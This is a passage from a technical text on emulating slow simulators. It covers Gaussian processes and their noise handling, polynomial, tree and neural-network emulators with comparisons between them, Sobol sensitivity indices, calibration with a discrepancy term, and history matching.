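| 0.8 | 13.5 | 9.45 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 16.6 | 9.24 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 74.0 | 8.72 | 0.16 | 0.43 |

The best-fitting length-scale is about 0.8, but 0.1 fits almost as well. At 0.1, the runs carry no information about one another and the emulator returns their average. The standard deviation at g = 1.5 ranges from 0.5 to 3.4 years across four rows that fit about equally well.

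The likelihood also has more than one peak. It dips slightly near 0.5, so a search that starts at 0.4 moves towards zero and never reaches 0.8. Neil Lawrence's lecture notes, *Emulation*, warn that the fit may miss the signal altogether if the starting length-scale is too small, and may smooth over real variation if it is too large. The usual precaution is to start the search from several places, as Hilton did.

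Most software then treats the best-fitting length-scales as if they were known. Hilton, following earlier authors, argues that this neglects only a minor source of uncertainty. That seems reasonable with 200 runs but is clearly false with three. The alternative is to average the predictions over all plausible length-scales, weighted by how well each explains the data, which takes more computing.

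Estimating σ² adds uncertainty too. Gramacy points out that the prediction then follows a Student-t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. With three runs, a 95% band extends 3.2 standard deviations on either side of the prediction instead of 2. In the worked example, that band runs from 7.5 to 11.0 years and does include the true value.

The choice of σ² affects only the uncertainty, because σ² cancels out of the prediction. Gramacy shows this with eight points from a sine wave of amplitude 5. An emulator with σ² fixed at 1 predicted the curve almost perfectly, but at the edges the true curve went well outside the emulator's uncertainty band. When σ² was estimated from the data, the band widened enough to contain the curve.

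### Cost and sparse approximations

Solving the equations that involve C takes the most computing time. That time grows with the cube of the number of runs, n, so doubling the runs makes this step take eight times as long. The search repeats the step for every length-scale it tries. Once the fit is finished, predictions are much faster, with the mean taking time proportional to n and the variance time proportional to n².

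Each solve takes a fraction of a second with a few hundred runs of a slow simulator, but computation becomes difficult with several thousand. At 10,000 runs, C has 100 million entries and takes up 800 megabytes, and each solve requires hundreds of billions of operations.

Sparse approximations avoid the full table. One family, which includes the pseudo-inputs that Snelson and Ghahramani proposed in 2006, summarises the n runs with a smaller set of m representative settings, so the work grows as n × m². With 10,000 runs and 200 pseudo-inputs, that is 400 million units of work instead of a trillion. However, the emulator blurs any detail finer than the spacing between the pseudo-inputs. Another approach fits a small Gaussian process to the 50 or so runs nearest each new setting. This can follow local changes in behaviour, but the predicted surface may have small jumps where the set of neighbours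 changes.

Simulators with random output reach these sizes most often, because they need repeated runs. Fortunately, repeats allow a large saving that involves no approximation.

### Simulators with random output

If a simulator's output is random, an emulator that passes exactly through every run fits the noise. The standard remedy is to add a noise variance, which geostatisticians call a *nugget*, to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix, so that the emulator passes near the runs instead of through them.

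Maximum likelihood can estimate the nugget together with the other hyperparameters. Gramacy added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the sine wave of height 5 and ran each of the eight inputs twice. The estimated noise was 1.24. Separating noise from signal can be difficult, because an emulator with a short length-scale can fit the same scatter as rapid changes in the underlying function.

Replication, running the simulator again at the same settings with a new random seed, is a direct way to measure the noise. Ankenman, Nelson and Staum (2010) built a method around it in *Stochastic Kriging for Simulation Metamodeling*. They separate the intrinsic uncertainty, which comes from the simulator's own randomness, from the extrinsic uncertainty about the shape of the function between runs. Suppose the researcher runs setting i a total of a_i times and the outputs have a sample variance of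 s_i². The emulator uses the average output at that setting, and the noise in this average is

s_i² / a_i

Stochastic kriging adds this number to the i-th diagonal entry of σ²C and otherwise uses the formulas above.

In the three-run example, suppose that 12, 6 and 4 are each averages of four noisy runs, with a sample variance of 4 at every setting (a standard deviation of two years). The noise variance of each average is then 4/4 = 1. With σ² kept at 16.56, the emulator predicts 11.57 years at g = 1 instead of 12, because it attributes part of that high average to noise and pulls the prediction towards the neighbouring values. The standard deviation at g = 1 rises from zero to 0.95 years. At g = 1.5 the prediction is 9.20 years, with a standard deviation of 0.98.

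That 0.98 is the uncertainty about the *average* of many runs. A single new run at g = 1.5 also has its own noise, so its standard deviation is √(0.97 + 4) = 2.2 years. The smaller figure is for questions about the average outcome and the larger for questions about one possible history.

Stochastic kriging works well with many replications. Ankenman and colleagues recommend at least ten at each setting, since a sample variance from only a few runs is unreliable. If the noise is normal, the relative error of the estimated variance is about 47% with ten runs and 63% with six. The method also gives no noise estimate at settings without runs, unless the researcher fits a second emulator to the sample variances.

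### Noise that changes across the input space

Many simulators are noisier at some settings than others. An emulator that assumes constant noise will be too uncertain where the noise is low and too confident where it is high. Its mean prediction can also be less accurate. Gramacy's chapter *Heteroskedasticity* (the term for varying noise) fits a constant-noise emulator to measurements of a head's acceleration in simulated motorcycle crashes. The readings have little noise before the impact and much more after it. The emulator fitted some of that later noise as signal, which shortened its length-scale and produced false wiggles before the impact.

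*Practical heteroskedastic Gaussian process modeling for large simulation experiments* (Binois, Gramacy and Ludkovski, 2016) fits two Gaussian processes together by maximum likelihood, one for the average output and one for the logarithm of the noise variance. The second process smooths the noise variance across settings, so even a setting with a single run contributes. It also estimates the noise at untried settings.

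Their method reduces computation by averaging repeated runs. If 1,000 runs cover only 100 distinct settings, the emulator can work with the 100 averages and a 100 × 100 matrix, plus one number that summarises the scatter, and get exactly the same answer as from all 1,000 runs. Gramacy timed this on an example with 100 settings and between 1 and 50 runs at each. The full calculation took 163 seconds and the short one took 0.03 seconds, and both gave the same estimated length-scales.

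Binois, Gramacy and Ludkovski tested their emulator on a simulation of a company that keeps eight kinds of parts in stock, splitting the data at random into fitting and test runs 100 times. It scored better than the constant-noise versions and the other practical alternatives. In one split, fitting it to 5,594 runs at 1,000 settings took about two hours and 20 minutes.

### When to repeat and when to explore

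Repeating a run adds no information if the simulator has no randomness. If the output is random, a researcher with a fixed budget has to choose between repeating runs and trying new settings.

In the noisy three-run example, suppose there is money for four more runs. Using all four at g = 1.5 would cut the standard deviation from 0.98 to 0.70 there and from 0.95 to 0.88 at g = 1. Repeating the run at g = 1 four times would cut it to 0.69 there and to 0.92 at g = 1.5. The two options are nearly equal because noise is the main source of uncertainty at both settings. Without noise, repeating the run at g = 1 would add nothing, while one run at g = 1.5 would remove all the uncertainty there.

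In *Replication or exploration?* (2017), Binois and colleagues choose between repeating a run and trying a new setting by scoring each possible next run on how much it would lower the emulator's variance, averaged over the whole input space. They proved that the best next run is a repeat when the noise is above a threshold that depends on the existing design. Gramacy illustrates the result with five settings and two hypothetical noise patterns that match at those five but differ in between. The best next run was a repeat at the quietest setting under one pattern, but a new setting under the other, in which the noise dipped sharply between two of the five.

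In practice this score rarely chooses an exact repeat. A run at g = 1.05 has a correlation of 0.999 with one at g = 1, so it is almost as informative about g = 1 and slightly more informative about other settings. But near-repeats don't measure the noise cleanly, and each one adds a row to the table. The score also considers only the next run, and the benefit of replication may take several runs to appear. Binois and colleagues therefore look several runs ahead. In a one-input example with a five-run horizon, their procedure collected 500 runs at only 70 distinct settings.

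This procedure needs an early estimate of the noise, so a researcher who plans a single batch can't use it. A small pilot with about ten replications at a few scattered settings provides that estimate. If the noise is small compared with the differences between settings, most of the remaining budget should go to new settings. More should go to replication if the noise is large or if the researcher wants to study the noise itself, for example to estimate the range of possible outcomes.

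### Marriage on a ring

Agent-based models combine most of these difficulties. Hilton's main test of emulation on them is the "Wedding Ring", a model of how social pressure shapes the age at which people marry. Simulated people live around a ring, and each has a network of relevant others. The more of these others are married, the further the person searches for a partner. Two inputs, a and b, set the shape of that response, and a third sets the distance over which people form their networks. Hilton used a version with British birth and death rates from 1950 to 2011, and emulated the share of people who were married, averaged over the simulation.

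The first emulator used a Latin hypercube of 200 settings, a weighted sum of the inputs as the trend, a squared-exponential kernel and a constant nugget. With each input rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the estimated length-scales were about 0.13 for both a and b, and 4 for network distance. The output changes within a small part of the range of a and b, and hardly depends on network distance. The noise had a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the departures from the trend.

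These length-scales also show how hard the model is to emulate. On Loeppky and colleagues' measure, its total sensitivity is about 59, well above the 20 at which their emulators were barely usable with ten runs per input. But Hilton had 67 runs per input, and only two of the three inputs matter.

The emulator passed a joint test on 50 new runs, but a set of 250 runs along a single line through the input space showed that it predicted poorly near a threshold in b. A small change in b there moves the population from a state in which many people stay single to one in which early marriages lead to many others. Elsewhere the emulator's uncertainty band was too wide, since all the runs lay well inside it.

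Hilton then tried an emulator with varying noise, using 400 settings with six replications each, for a total of 2,400 runs. One Gaussian process smoothed the logarithms of the sample variances, and a second used these smoothed variances as its noise term. The new emulator followed the threshold more closely and had narrower bands elsewhere. Hilton cautions that part of the improvement may come from having twice as many settings.

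The emulator still did badly at the threshold itself. Each input has a single length-scale for the whole space, so the emulator can't be smooth on both sides of the threshold and steep across it. The noise emulator seemed to smooth over the threshold too, perhaps because few of the 400 settings were close to it. Hilton suggests placing new runs where the emulator's slope is steepest and using a kernel whose correlations fall off faster. More replications at the existing settings would measure the noise better, but wouldn't add settings near the threshold.

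### When the same inputs lead to two different outcomes

The Wedding Ring's output changes abruptly between neighbouring settings. Other simulators can produce two very different results from the *same* setting, depending on the random seed. In a simulated epidemic, for example, chance can determine whether the infection spreads or dies out early. Gramacy's chapter on varying noise includes such a model, with 10,407 runs across 200 combinations of initially infected and susceptible people. According to the emulator, the number of eventual infections is most uncertain when a moderate number of infected people enter a large susceptible population.

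Predicting the average is misleading when runs split into two distinct groups. Suppose the gap G is 12 orders of magnitude and chance decides at the start of each run whether growth is 3 or 1 orders of magnitude a year. Half the runs take four years and the other half take 12. The mean is eight years and the standard deviation is four, so an emulator that treats the noise as normal would put a 55% probability on a wait of between 5 and 11 years, although no run ends in that range.

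More replications don't help. With 64 runs at this setting, the standard error of the average falls to half a year. The emulator then gives a narrow interval around eight years, which is the correct average but not a possible outcome.

The average can also be misleading about what an input does. Suppose that spending more on chips raises the chance of fast growth from 50% to 75%. Fast runs still take four years and slow ones 12, but the average wait falls from eight years to six because more of the runs are fast. The same fall in the average would occur if every run finished two years sooner. Averaging the fox and bandicoot scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 creates the same ambiguity. An average of 0.5 could mean that the bandicoots survive alone every time, or that half the runs end in extinction and half in coexistence.

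A better approach is to sort the runs at each setting into groups, such as fast and slow, then fit one emulator to the groups' probabilities and a separate one to the output within each group. In the example, the first would predict a 50% chance of fast growth, and the others would predict four and 12 years. Together they give the average, 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 8 years, and the chance of finishing within five years. If the groups overlap, the researcher has to estimate which group each run belongs to, which takes more runs.

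Emulating the median instead of the average doesn't solve the problem. The median is 4 years when the chance of fast growth is above one half and 12 years when it is below, and a smooth emulator will fit that jump poorly.

Splits are easy to miss when there are few replications. If one run in ten takes the slow path, ten replications will contain no slow run 35% of the time, and 29 are needed to bring that chance below 5%. Plotting the individual runs at a few settings is an easy way to look for splits. An emulator that lets the noise variance differ between settings can suggest where to look, because the variance from a split is largest where the two paths are equally likely. In the example, the variance is 16 when half the runs are fast, 12 when three in four are, and zero when all are.

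## Polynomial, tree and neural-network emulators

A Gaussian process predicts poorly where a simulator's output jumps, as Hilton found at the threshold in the marriage model, and it becomes slow to fit with several thousand runs. Polynomials, decision trees and neural networks can handle far more runs, and trees and networks also predict better near jumps. But most need extra work to produce an uncertainty estimate.

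### Quadratic response surfaces

A *response surface* is a polynomial formula, usually a quadratic, that a researcher fits to the runs by least squares. For two inputs u and v it is

y = b₀ + b₁u + b₂v + b₃u² + b₄v² + b₅uv

The coefficients are easiest to compare if every input runs from −1 to 1. For y = G/g, with G between 2 and 12 and g between 1 and 3, that means setting u = (G − 7)/5 and v = g − 2. Nine runs, at every combination of G = 2, 7, 12 and g = 1, 2, 3, give

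y ≈ 3.5 + 3.06u − 2.33v + 1.17v² − 1.67uv

The wait at the centre is 3.5 years, and raising G from the centre to the top of its range adds about three years. The positive v² coefficient means that each further increase in g saves less time. The negative uv coefficient means that G matters more when growth is slow, so the same increase in G adds 4.7 years at g = 1 but only 1.4 at g = 3. There is no u² term because the wait rises linearly with G. The main reason to use a quadratic is that its coefficients are easy to interpret in this way. *Traditional and novel approaches to palaeoclimate modelling* (2012) recommends keeping emulators as simple as possible so that their parameters can be interpreted in terms of the system.

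The quadratic doesn't pass through the simulator runs it was fitted to. At G = 12 and g = 2 it gives 6.56 years, but the simulator gives 6. Ordinary regression formulas treat this difference as random noise, although a second run would give 6 again. The error comes from the quadratic's shape, so it tends to have the same sign across a whole region, and the usual uncertainty bands can be badly wrong there.

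A full quadratic in d inputs has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients. With ten inputs there are 66: a constant, 10 slopes, 10 squares and 45 products of pairs. With 20 inputs there are 231, more than the 200 runs under the ten-per-input rule, so the researcher has to drop terms. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) describes a common compromise, in which a polynomial fits the broad shape and a local model, often a Gaussian process, fits the residuals.

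A *polynomial chaos* emulator is a polynomial whose terms are uncorrelated with one another when the inputs vary over their assumed ranges. The variance of its output is therefore the sum of the variances of its terms, which makes it easy to work out where the variance comes from. When the nine-run quadratic is rewritten this way, G accounts for 58% of the variance, g for 36% and their interaction for 6%. These shares match the true ones to the nearest percent, although the quadratic overstates the total variance by 24%.

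### Trees

A regression tree is a decision tree that splits the runs into groups by their inputs and predicts the average output of each final group. With G = 12 and runs at g = 1, 2 and 3, a full tree splits at 1.5 and 2.5. It predicts 12 years for g below 1.5, 6 years for g between 1.5 and 2.5, and 4 years for g above 2.5. At g = 1.49 it predicts 12 years, while the true answer is 8.05 years.

A tree approximates the surface with flat steps, so it is a poor choice when the output is smooth and there are few runs. It works well when the output jumps, because a single split can represent a sudden change at one value of one input without disturbing the fit elsewhere. A boundary that depends on two inputs together, such as G/g = 5, needs many splits, which approximate it as a staircase.

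*Random forests* average many trees, each fitted to a random resample of the runs. *Gradient-boosted trees* add small trees one after another, each fitted to the remaining errors of the trees before it. Both make the steps in the predicted surface smaller, but the surface is still piecewise constant.

### Neural networks

A neural network with one hidden layer computes

y = b + Σ w_k tanh(a_k · x + c_k)

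where each tanh unit is an S-shaped curve across the input space. Large weights a_k make the curve nearly a step, and small ones make it nearly a straight line. A network can therefore be steep at a threshold and gentle on both sides of it, which a Gaussian process with one length-scale per input can't do.

This flexibility requires many weights. A network with ten inputs and nine hidden layers of 50 units has about 21,000, often far more than the number of runs. Many networks then fit the runs equally well, and which one the researcher gets depends on the random starting weights and on settings such as the penalty for large weights.

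### Uncertainty from ensembles and conformal prediction

One way to get an uncertainty estimate is to fit an *ensemble* of, say, 20 networks from different random starts and use the spread of their predictions. The spread understates the uncertainty if all the networks make the same mistake.

Boosted trees need more care because each tree corrects the others rather than making a separate prediction. Rumsey, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *All Emulators are Wrong, Many are Useful, and Some are More Useful*, call it dubious to treat the spread among the trees as uncertainty. For random forests, they refit the forest to 100 resamples of the runs and estimate uncertainty from the spread of the forests' predictions.

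*Conformal prediction* works with any emulator. Suppose a researcher holds back 19 runs, and the emulator's largest error on them is 0.8 years. A new run at a randomly chosen setting has a one in 20 chance of a larger error than all 19, so an interval of ±0.8 years around the emulator's prediction has at least a 95% chance of containing the new output.

That guarantee holds only on average over the whole input space. In this simple version the interval has the same width everywhere, so it may be too wide in most places and much too narrow near a threshold. The method also uses up simulation runs, except with random forests, where each tree leaves out about a third of the runs and can be tested on those.

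### Nine methods on a social care model

*Using machine learning as a surrogate model for agent-based simulations* (Angione, Silverman and Yaneske, 2022) compared nine methods for emulating an agent-based model of social care in the UK. Simulated people age, marry, move house and look after relatives from 1860 to 2050, and the output is the annual cost of care per person in the final year. The team varied ten inputs, such as the retirement age and the hours of care that working adults provide. They used separate designs of 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 runs and kept a fifth of each for testing.

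The table uses figures from the preprint *Using Machine Learning to Emulate Agent-Based Simulations* (2020) to show six of the methods' training times and mean squared errors on the test runs. The support vector machine predicts with a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions centred on some of the training runs.

| Method | 200 runs | 400 runs | 800 runs | 1,600 runs | Training time, 1,600 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
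| Neural network | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 695 s |
| Support vector machine | 5.25 | 2.59 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 14 s |
| Gaussian process | 4.28 | 1.93 | 0.33 | 37.02 | 18 s |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 3.78 | 2.53 | 0.45 | 2.77 | 4 s |
| Linear regression | 5.24 | 4.37 | 13.44 | 24.18 | 4 s |
| Single decision tree | 19.73 | 14.32 | 3.86 | 2.25 | 2 s |

Angione and colleagues conclude that neural networks and boosted trees beat Gaussian processes in most scenarios. The networks beat them at all four training-set sizes, but the trees did so only at 200 and 1,600 runs. The networks took far longer to train, but this hardly matters when each simulator run takes several minutes. At three minutes each, 1,600 runs take 80 hours, and training the network adds 12 minutes.

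The result at 1,600 runs is hard to interpret. The team reports that the decision tree predicted the same cost at every setting, yet its error was lower than that of the boosted trees and a sixteenth of the Gaussian process's. They attribute the Gaussian process's failure to the simulator's jagged output. But it had done nearly as well as the network at 800 runs, and adding runs doesn't make the output more jagged. A failed fit or a few extreme outputs in the training data seem at least as likely, especially since linear regression also failed at 1,600 runs. The study also used only one random split per design and did little tuning.

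### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Rumsey and colleagues tested 32 emulators, at close to default settings, on 60 formulas and 40 datasets from real simulators. They scored each emulator on its whole predictive distribution, so an overconfident one scored worse even if its point predictions were good.

With 1,000 runs and no noise, Gaussian processes, including an approximate version for large datasets, took the top four places. When the team added noise with a tenth of the signal's variance, the best method was projection pursuit regression, which sums curves that each depend on one weighted combination of the inputs. Bayesian additive regression trees, which sum small trees and estimate uncertainty, rose from 16th to eighth. A small Bayesian neural network ranked near the bottom without noise, while another network method ranked ninth, and second on the datasets with at least 2,000 runs.

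Twenty-six of the 32 methods had the best score in at least one test. All the test functions were deterministic and had a single output, so the ranking may not hold for simulators whose noise varies across the input space. The team disclosed that it developed some of the methods it tested, including the projection pursuit emulator.

Pretrained tabular models are a newer alternative. TabPFN is a neural network trained on a wide variety of artificial datasets. Given the table of runs and the new settings, it returns a predictive distribution without any fitting. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compared version 2.5 with Gaussian processes on six formulas with 4 to 40 inputs, using 10 or 40 runs per input.

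Neither the Gaussian process nor TabPFN was consistently more accurate. On a ten-input wing-weight formula with 100 runs and little noise, the Gaussian process's typical error was 1.6% of the output's standard deviation, compared with 3.3% for TabPFN. On the ten-input Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a curved valley, TabPFN's error with 400 runs was 10.5%, compared with 33.7% for the Gaussian process. Much of that gap came from the Gaussian process's default kernel, and a different kernel greatly improved its results.

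With 40 runs of a four-input buckling formula, the Gaussian process made better predictions than TabPFN, but its intervals were so narrow that it scored much worse on uncertainty. TabPFN was faster when there were many runs. With 1,600 runs and 40 inputs, the Gaussian process took about 14 minutes on one of the formulas, while TabPFN took five seconds on a graphics card or two minutes on an ordinary processor.

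### Boosted trees that choose their own runs

In *Agent-Based Model Calibration using Machine Learning Surrogates*, Lamperti, Roventini and Sani (2017) used boosted trees to search for input settings at which a simulation behaves realistically. Their two simulators were an asset-pricing model, in which traders switch between forecasting rules, and a growth model, in which firms explore islands that represent new technologies. They argue that small changes in the inputs of such models can have abrupt effects, which a smooth Gaussian process would blur.

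In the asset-pricing model, a setting counted as good if the simulated daily returns passed a statistical test of similarity to those of the S&P 500 from 2013 to 2015. Fewer than 1% of settings in either model met the criterion, so a one-off design would waste most of its runs. The team therefore added runs in stages, each time randomly choosing a few settings that the trees predicted to be good. If there were none, the team ran the settings with the least certain predictions.

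With 2,500 runs of the asset-pricing model, the trees found about 75% of the good settings when trained only on pass or fail, and almost 95% when trained on the test's p-value. With 500 runs, the trees trained on p-values still found about 70%. Unlike a pass/fail result, a p-value shows whether a failed setting came close to passing. This is a good reason to emulate a number and apply the threshold afterwards.

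The trees predicted about 500 times faster than the asset-pricing model ran, and 3,750 times faster than the growth model. However, the team used the same random seed in all these experiments, so the trees learned the surface for only that seed. A further test on the growth model averaged 100 seeds at each of 500 settings, which takes 50,000 runs. In that test, 94.7% of the settings that the trees predicted to have sustained growth did have it, against 94.2% for logistic regression, a much simpler method. Correcting the trees' probabilities raised their share to 99.3%. The 2017 paper didn't compare the trees with a Gaussian process.

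Angione and colleagues tried XGBoost, the same boosted-tree software, on the care model and couldn't get a usable emulator. XGBoost's success on two small economic models doesn't guarantee that it will work on other simulators.

### Automated comparison

Some researchers use software to choose among the many types of emulator. *AutoEmulate* (Jersakova, Greenbury and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python package that fits a library of emulators to a table of inputs and a table of outputs. It tunes each emulator and compares them by cross-validation, which splits the runs into parts and predicts each part in turn with an emulator fitted to the others. The package can then use the best emulator for sensitivity analysis, calibration or choosing further runs. Other broad toolkits, such as OpenTURNS and PyApprox, leave the comparison between types of emulator to the user.

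Automating the choice of emulator doesn't add information. With only 60 runs, the difference between two emulators' scores may be smaller than the variation from how the runs happen to be split. The chosen emulator's score is also somewhat optimistic, because the software picked it for doing well on those same runs.

### Choosing an emulator

The evidence supports a rough rule:

| Situation | Start with | Uncertainty |
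|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1,000 runs, smooth output | Gaussian process | Built in |
| Same, but the reader needs a simple formula | Quadratic, if it tests nearly as well | Errors on held-back runs |
| Abrupt thresholds | Boosted trees, or separate Gaussian processes on each side | Conformal, or built in |
| Several thousand runs | Approximate Gaussian process, Bayesian trees or neural network | Built in for the first two, ensemble or conformal for most networks |

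Gaussian processes can compete with other emulators even when there are many inputs. Lamperti and colleagues say that they are hard to use with more than 20, but when Johnson and colleagues fitted them to four formulas with 40 inputs and 400 runs, the Gaussian processes were more accurate than TabPFN on all four. Their errors were still about a quarter to a half of the output's standard deviation. With that many inputs, finding out which ones matter and dropping the rest may help more than changing the emulator.

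Some tasks need better uncertainty estimates than others. Ruling out settings or choosing the next run requires a reliable interval at each setting, so a Gaussian process or Bayesian trees are safer than a network whose conformal intervals all have the same width. A sensitivity analysis can tolerate moderate errors, according to Rumsey and colleagues, though an emulator that fits noise can distort the results.

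Fitting two emulators of different types is also worthwhile. Saves and colleagues warn that equally accurate emulators can rely on quite different relationships between inputs and output. If a Gaussian process and boosted trees predict equally well but differ in which input matters most, the researcher needs more runs in the region where their predictions differ.

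## Sensitivity analysis, calibration and the search for scenarios

Once an emulator predicts a slow simulator's output well, a researcher can use it to measure how much each input matters, look for input values that make the output match real observations, and find the combinations of inputs that lead to a particular outcome.

### Sobol indices

A Sobol index is the share of an output's variance that is due to one input, or to several inputs acting together. The researcher first gives every input a range and assumes that the inputs vary independently. The *first-order* index of G is then

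S_G = Var(E[y | G]) / Var(y)

where E[y | G] is the average output at a fixed G, over all values of the other inputs. If that average hardly moves as G changes, the index is close to zero.

The *total* index also counts interactions. For the running example it is

T_G = E[Var(y | g)] / Var(y)

This is the share of the variance that remains, on average, after fixing every input except G.

An input can have a first-order index of zero and still strongly affect the output. Suppose the output is u × v and both inputs run from −1 to 1. Averaging over v gives zero at every value of u, and vice versa, so both first-order indices are zero. But both total indices are 100%, because all the variance comes from the interaction between the two inputs. A researcher who wants to drop an input should therefore check that its total index is small.

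The indices for y = G/g have an exact solution because y is the product of two independent quantities, G and 1/g. With G uniform between 2 and 12, its mean is 7 and its variance is 10²/12 = 8.33. With g uniform between 1 and 3, the mean of 1/g is (ln 3)/2 = 0.549 and its variance is 1/3 − 0.549² = 0.0316. The variance of y then splits into three parts:

| Source | Formula | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
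| G alone | Var(G) × mean(1/g)² | 2.51 | 58% |
| g alone | mean(G)² × Var(1/g) | 1.55 | 36% |
| G and g together | Var(G) × Var(1/g) | 0.26 | 6% |
| Total | | 4.33 | 100% |

The total indices are 64% for G and 42% for g. They add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

These shares depend on the ranges as much as on the formula:

| Case | G alone | g alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
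| g from 1 to 3 | 58% | 36% | 6% |
| g from 0.5 to 3 | 33% | 57% | 10% |
| g from 1.5 to 2.5 | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| g from 1 to 3, logarithm of years | 71% | 29% | 0% |

Lowering the bottom of g's range from 1 to 0.5 makes g the more important input. Taking the logarithm of the output removes the interaction, because log y is additive. So whether growth matters more than the gap depends on the simulator, the input ranges and the output scale. This is a serious limitation for models of AI growth, whose input ranges are largely a matter of judgment.

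Most simulators have no exact solution, so researchers estimate the indices by sampling. They draw pairs of settings that share the same value of G but differ in everything else. The correlation between the two outputs estimates G's first-order index. For the total index, they change only G within each pair. Half the average squared difference between the outputs, divided by the output variance, estimates T_G. The standard scheme needs N(d + 2) runs for d inputs and a sample size of N. With ten inputs and N = 10,000, that is 120,000 runs, or 41 years at three hours each. An emulator can usually do these runs in seconds or minutes. With a Gaussian process, researchers can also repeat the calculation on several functions drawn from the fitted distribution to see how much the emulator's uncertainty affects the indices.

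When a simulator is random, chance also accounts for a share of the output variance. If chance adds a standard deviation of one year to every wait, the variance rises from 4.33 to 5.33. Chance then accounts for 19% of the variance, G for 47%, g for 29% and the interaction between G and g for 5%. An emulator of the average output excludes the variance due to chance, so the index for G computed from it is still 58%.

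### Calibration with a discrepancy term

A sensitivity analysis needs no data from the real world, but calibration does. Gramacy's chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* uses the time a plastic ball takes to fall. The experimenter knows the height of each drop, but the drag on the ball is an unknown input that has to be estimated from the measured times. Kennedy and O'Hagan describe this kind of problem with the equation

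z(x) = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is an observation made under known conditions x, such as the height. The simulator is f, and θ stands for the unknown inputs at their best values. The model discrepancy is δ(x), and ε is measurement error. The method models f with one Gaussian process, fitted to simulator runs over x and θ, and δ with another. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution for θ and δ, conditional on the observations.

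Calibration is difficult because θ and δ can trade off against each other. Suppose a gap of G = 6 took five years to close. The simulator matches this with g = 1.2 and no discrepancy, with g = 1.5 and a discrepancy of one year, or with g = 2 and a discrepancy of two years. Observations at other gap sizes don't determine g either, because for any g some discrepancy curve δ(G) makes up the difference exactly.

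Leaving the discrepancy out is worse. In his talk *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, O'Hagan (2016) used the example of a machine whose output is supposed to be β times the effort put in. The true β is 0.65, but friction takes a growing share of the work as effort rises. Fitting a straight line to 91 observations with effort between 2 and 6 gave β = 0.528 with a standard deviation of 0.007, which is 17 standard deviations from the true value. Unlimited data from the same range would remove the uncertainty but still give 0.529. With effort between 0.1 and 2, unlimited data would give 0.605.

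Adding a Gaussian process for δ gave a much wider distribution for β, which no longer narrowed around a wrong value as data accumulated but still missed 0.65. Predictions of the machine's output improved, but only inside the range of the data. Beyond that range, the data gave no information about δ, so the predictions fell back on the calibrated simulator. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) likewise describes the method as unstable for estimating inputs but more robust for predicting the real system. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) adds that the researcher's initial assumptions about δ can keep influencing the estimate of θ however much data is collected.

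The missing information has to come from outside the data. For the machine, O'Hagan required δ to be zero at zero effort and to fall as effort rises, as knowledge of friction suggests. Another approach is to restrict δ mathematically. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) uses an *orthogonality constraint*, which typically stops δ from imitating the effect of a small change in θ. This makes θ easier to estimate but changes what it means. For the machine, β would become the slope that fits best over the observed range (0.565 for effort between 0.1 and 4) rather than the physical rate of 0.65.

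Fitting everything jointly can also make the emulator less accurate, because the field data may pull its predictions away from the simulator runs it is supposed to reproduce. Gramacy favours a simpler procedure from Liu, Bayarri and Berger (2009), which fits the emulator to the simulator runs alone and only then estimates θ and δ.

### History matching

History matching asks for less than a full probability distribution. It rules out input settings whose emulated output is too far from the observations, and keeps the rest. Kimpton, Challenor and Salter (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Agent Based Models*, a tutorial built around a simulation of wolves and sheep, define the *implausibility* of a setting x as

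I(x) = |z − E[f(x)]| / √(Var(e) + Var(d) + Var(f(x)))

The numerator is the distance between the observation z and the emulator's prediction. The denominator combines the variances of the measurement error e, the model discrepancy d and the emulator. For a random simulator, *Bayesian History Matching of Complex Infectious Disease Models Using Emulation* (Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues, 2015) adds the variance between runs at the same setting.

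The usual cut-off is 3, based on Pukelsheim's theorem that any continuous distribution with a single peak has at least 95% of its probability within three standard deviations of its mean. A setting that truly matches the observation will therefore score above 3 at most 5% of the time.

The three-run emulator from the section on Gaussian processes, with G = 12 and runs at g = 1, 2 and 3, illustrates this. If someone observes a wait of eight years with no measurement error, the simulator reproduces it exactly at g = 1.5.

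| g | Emulator's prediction | Its standard deviation | Implausibility, no discrepancy | Implausibility, discrepancy of 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | Infinite | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 9.24 | 0.54 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | Infinite | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 4.08 | 0.54 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | Infinite | 4.0 |

With no discrepancy, the correct setting scores 2.3, so a cut-off of 2 would have rejected it because of an error in the emulator. With a discrepancy standard deviation of one year, the method keeps growth rates between about 1.2 and 2.2. The same rule applied directly to the simulator would keep rates from 1.1 to 2.4, so using the emulator rules out some acceptable settings at both ends.

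The researcher then repeats the process in *waves* inside the remaining region, as in the HPV study. The emulator usually improves from wave to wave, because the runs are closer together and the output varies less over a smaller region. But researchers don't normally reconsider a setting discarded in an early wave, so it is worth testing the emulator before discarding settings in each wave.

When a simulator has several outputs, each setting has one implausibility score per output, and the simplest rule judges the setting by its highest score (*Emulation and History Matching using the hmer Package*, 2022). This rule is strict when there are many outputs. If the errors are normal and independent, a setting that truly matches has a 0.3% chance of failing on one output and about a 5% chance of failing on at least one of 18. Some researchers therefore use the second or third highest score, which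 also protects against a single bad emulator.

Andrianakis and colleagues matched an HIV simulator with 22 inputs to 18 observations from Uganda. After nine waves, a run from the remaining region had a 65% chance of fitting all 18. For illustration, they set the discrepancy for each output to 10% of the variance of the simulator runs, but they recommend asking experts for a proper estimate.

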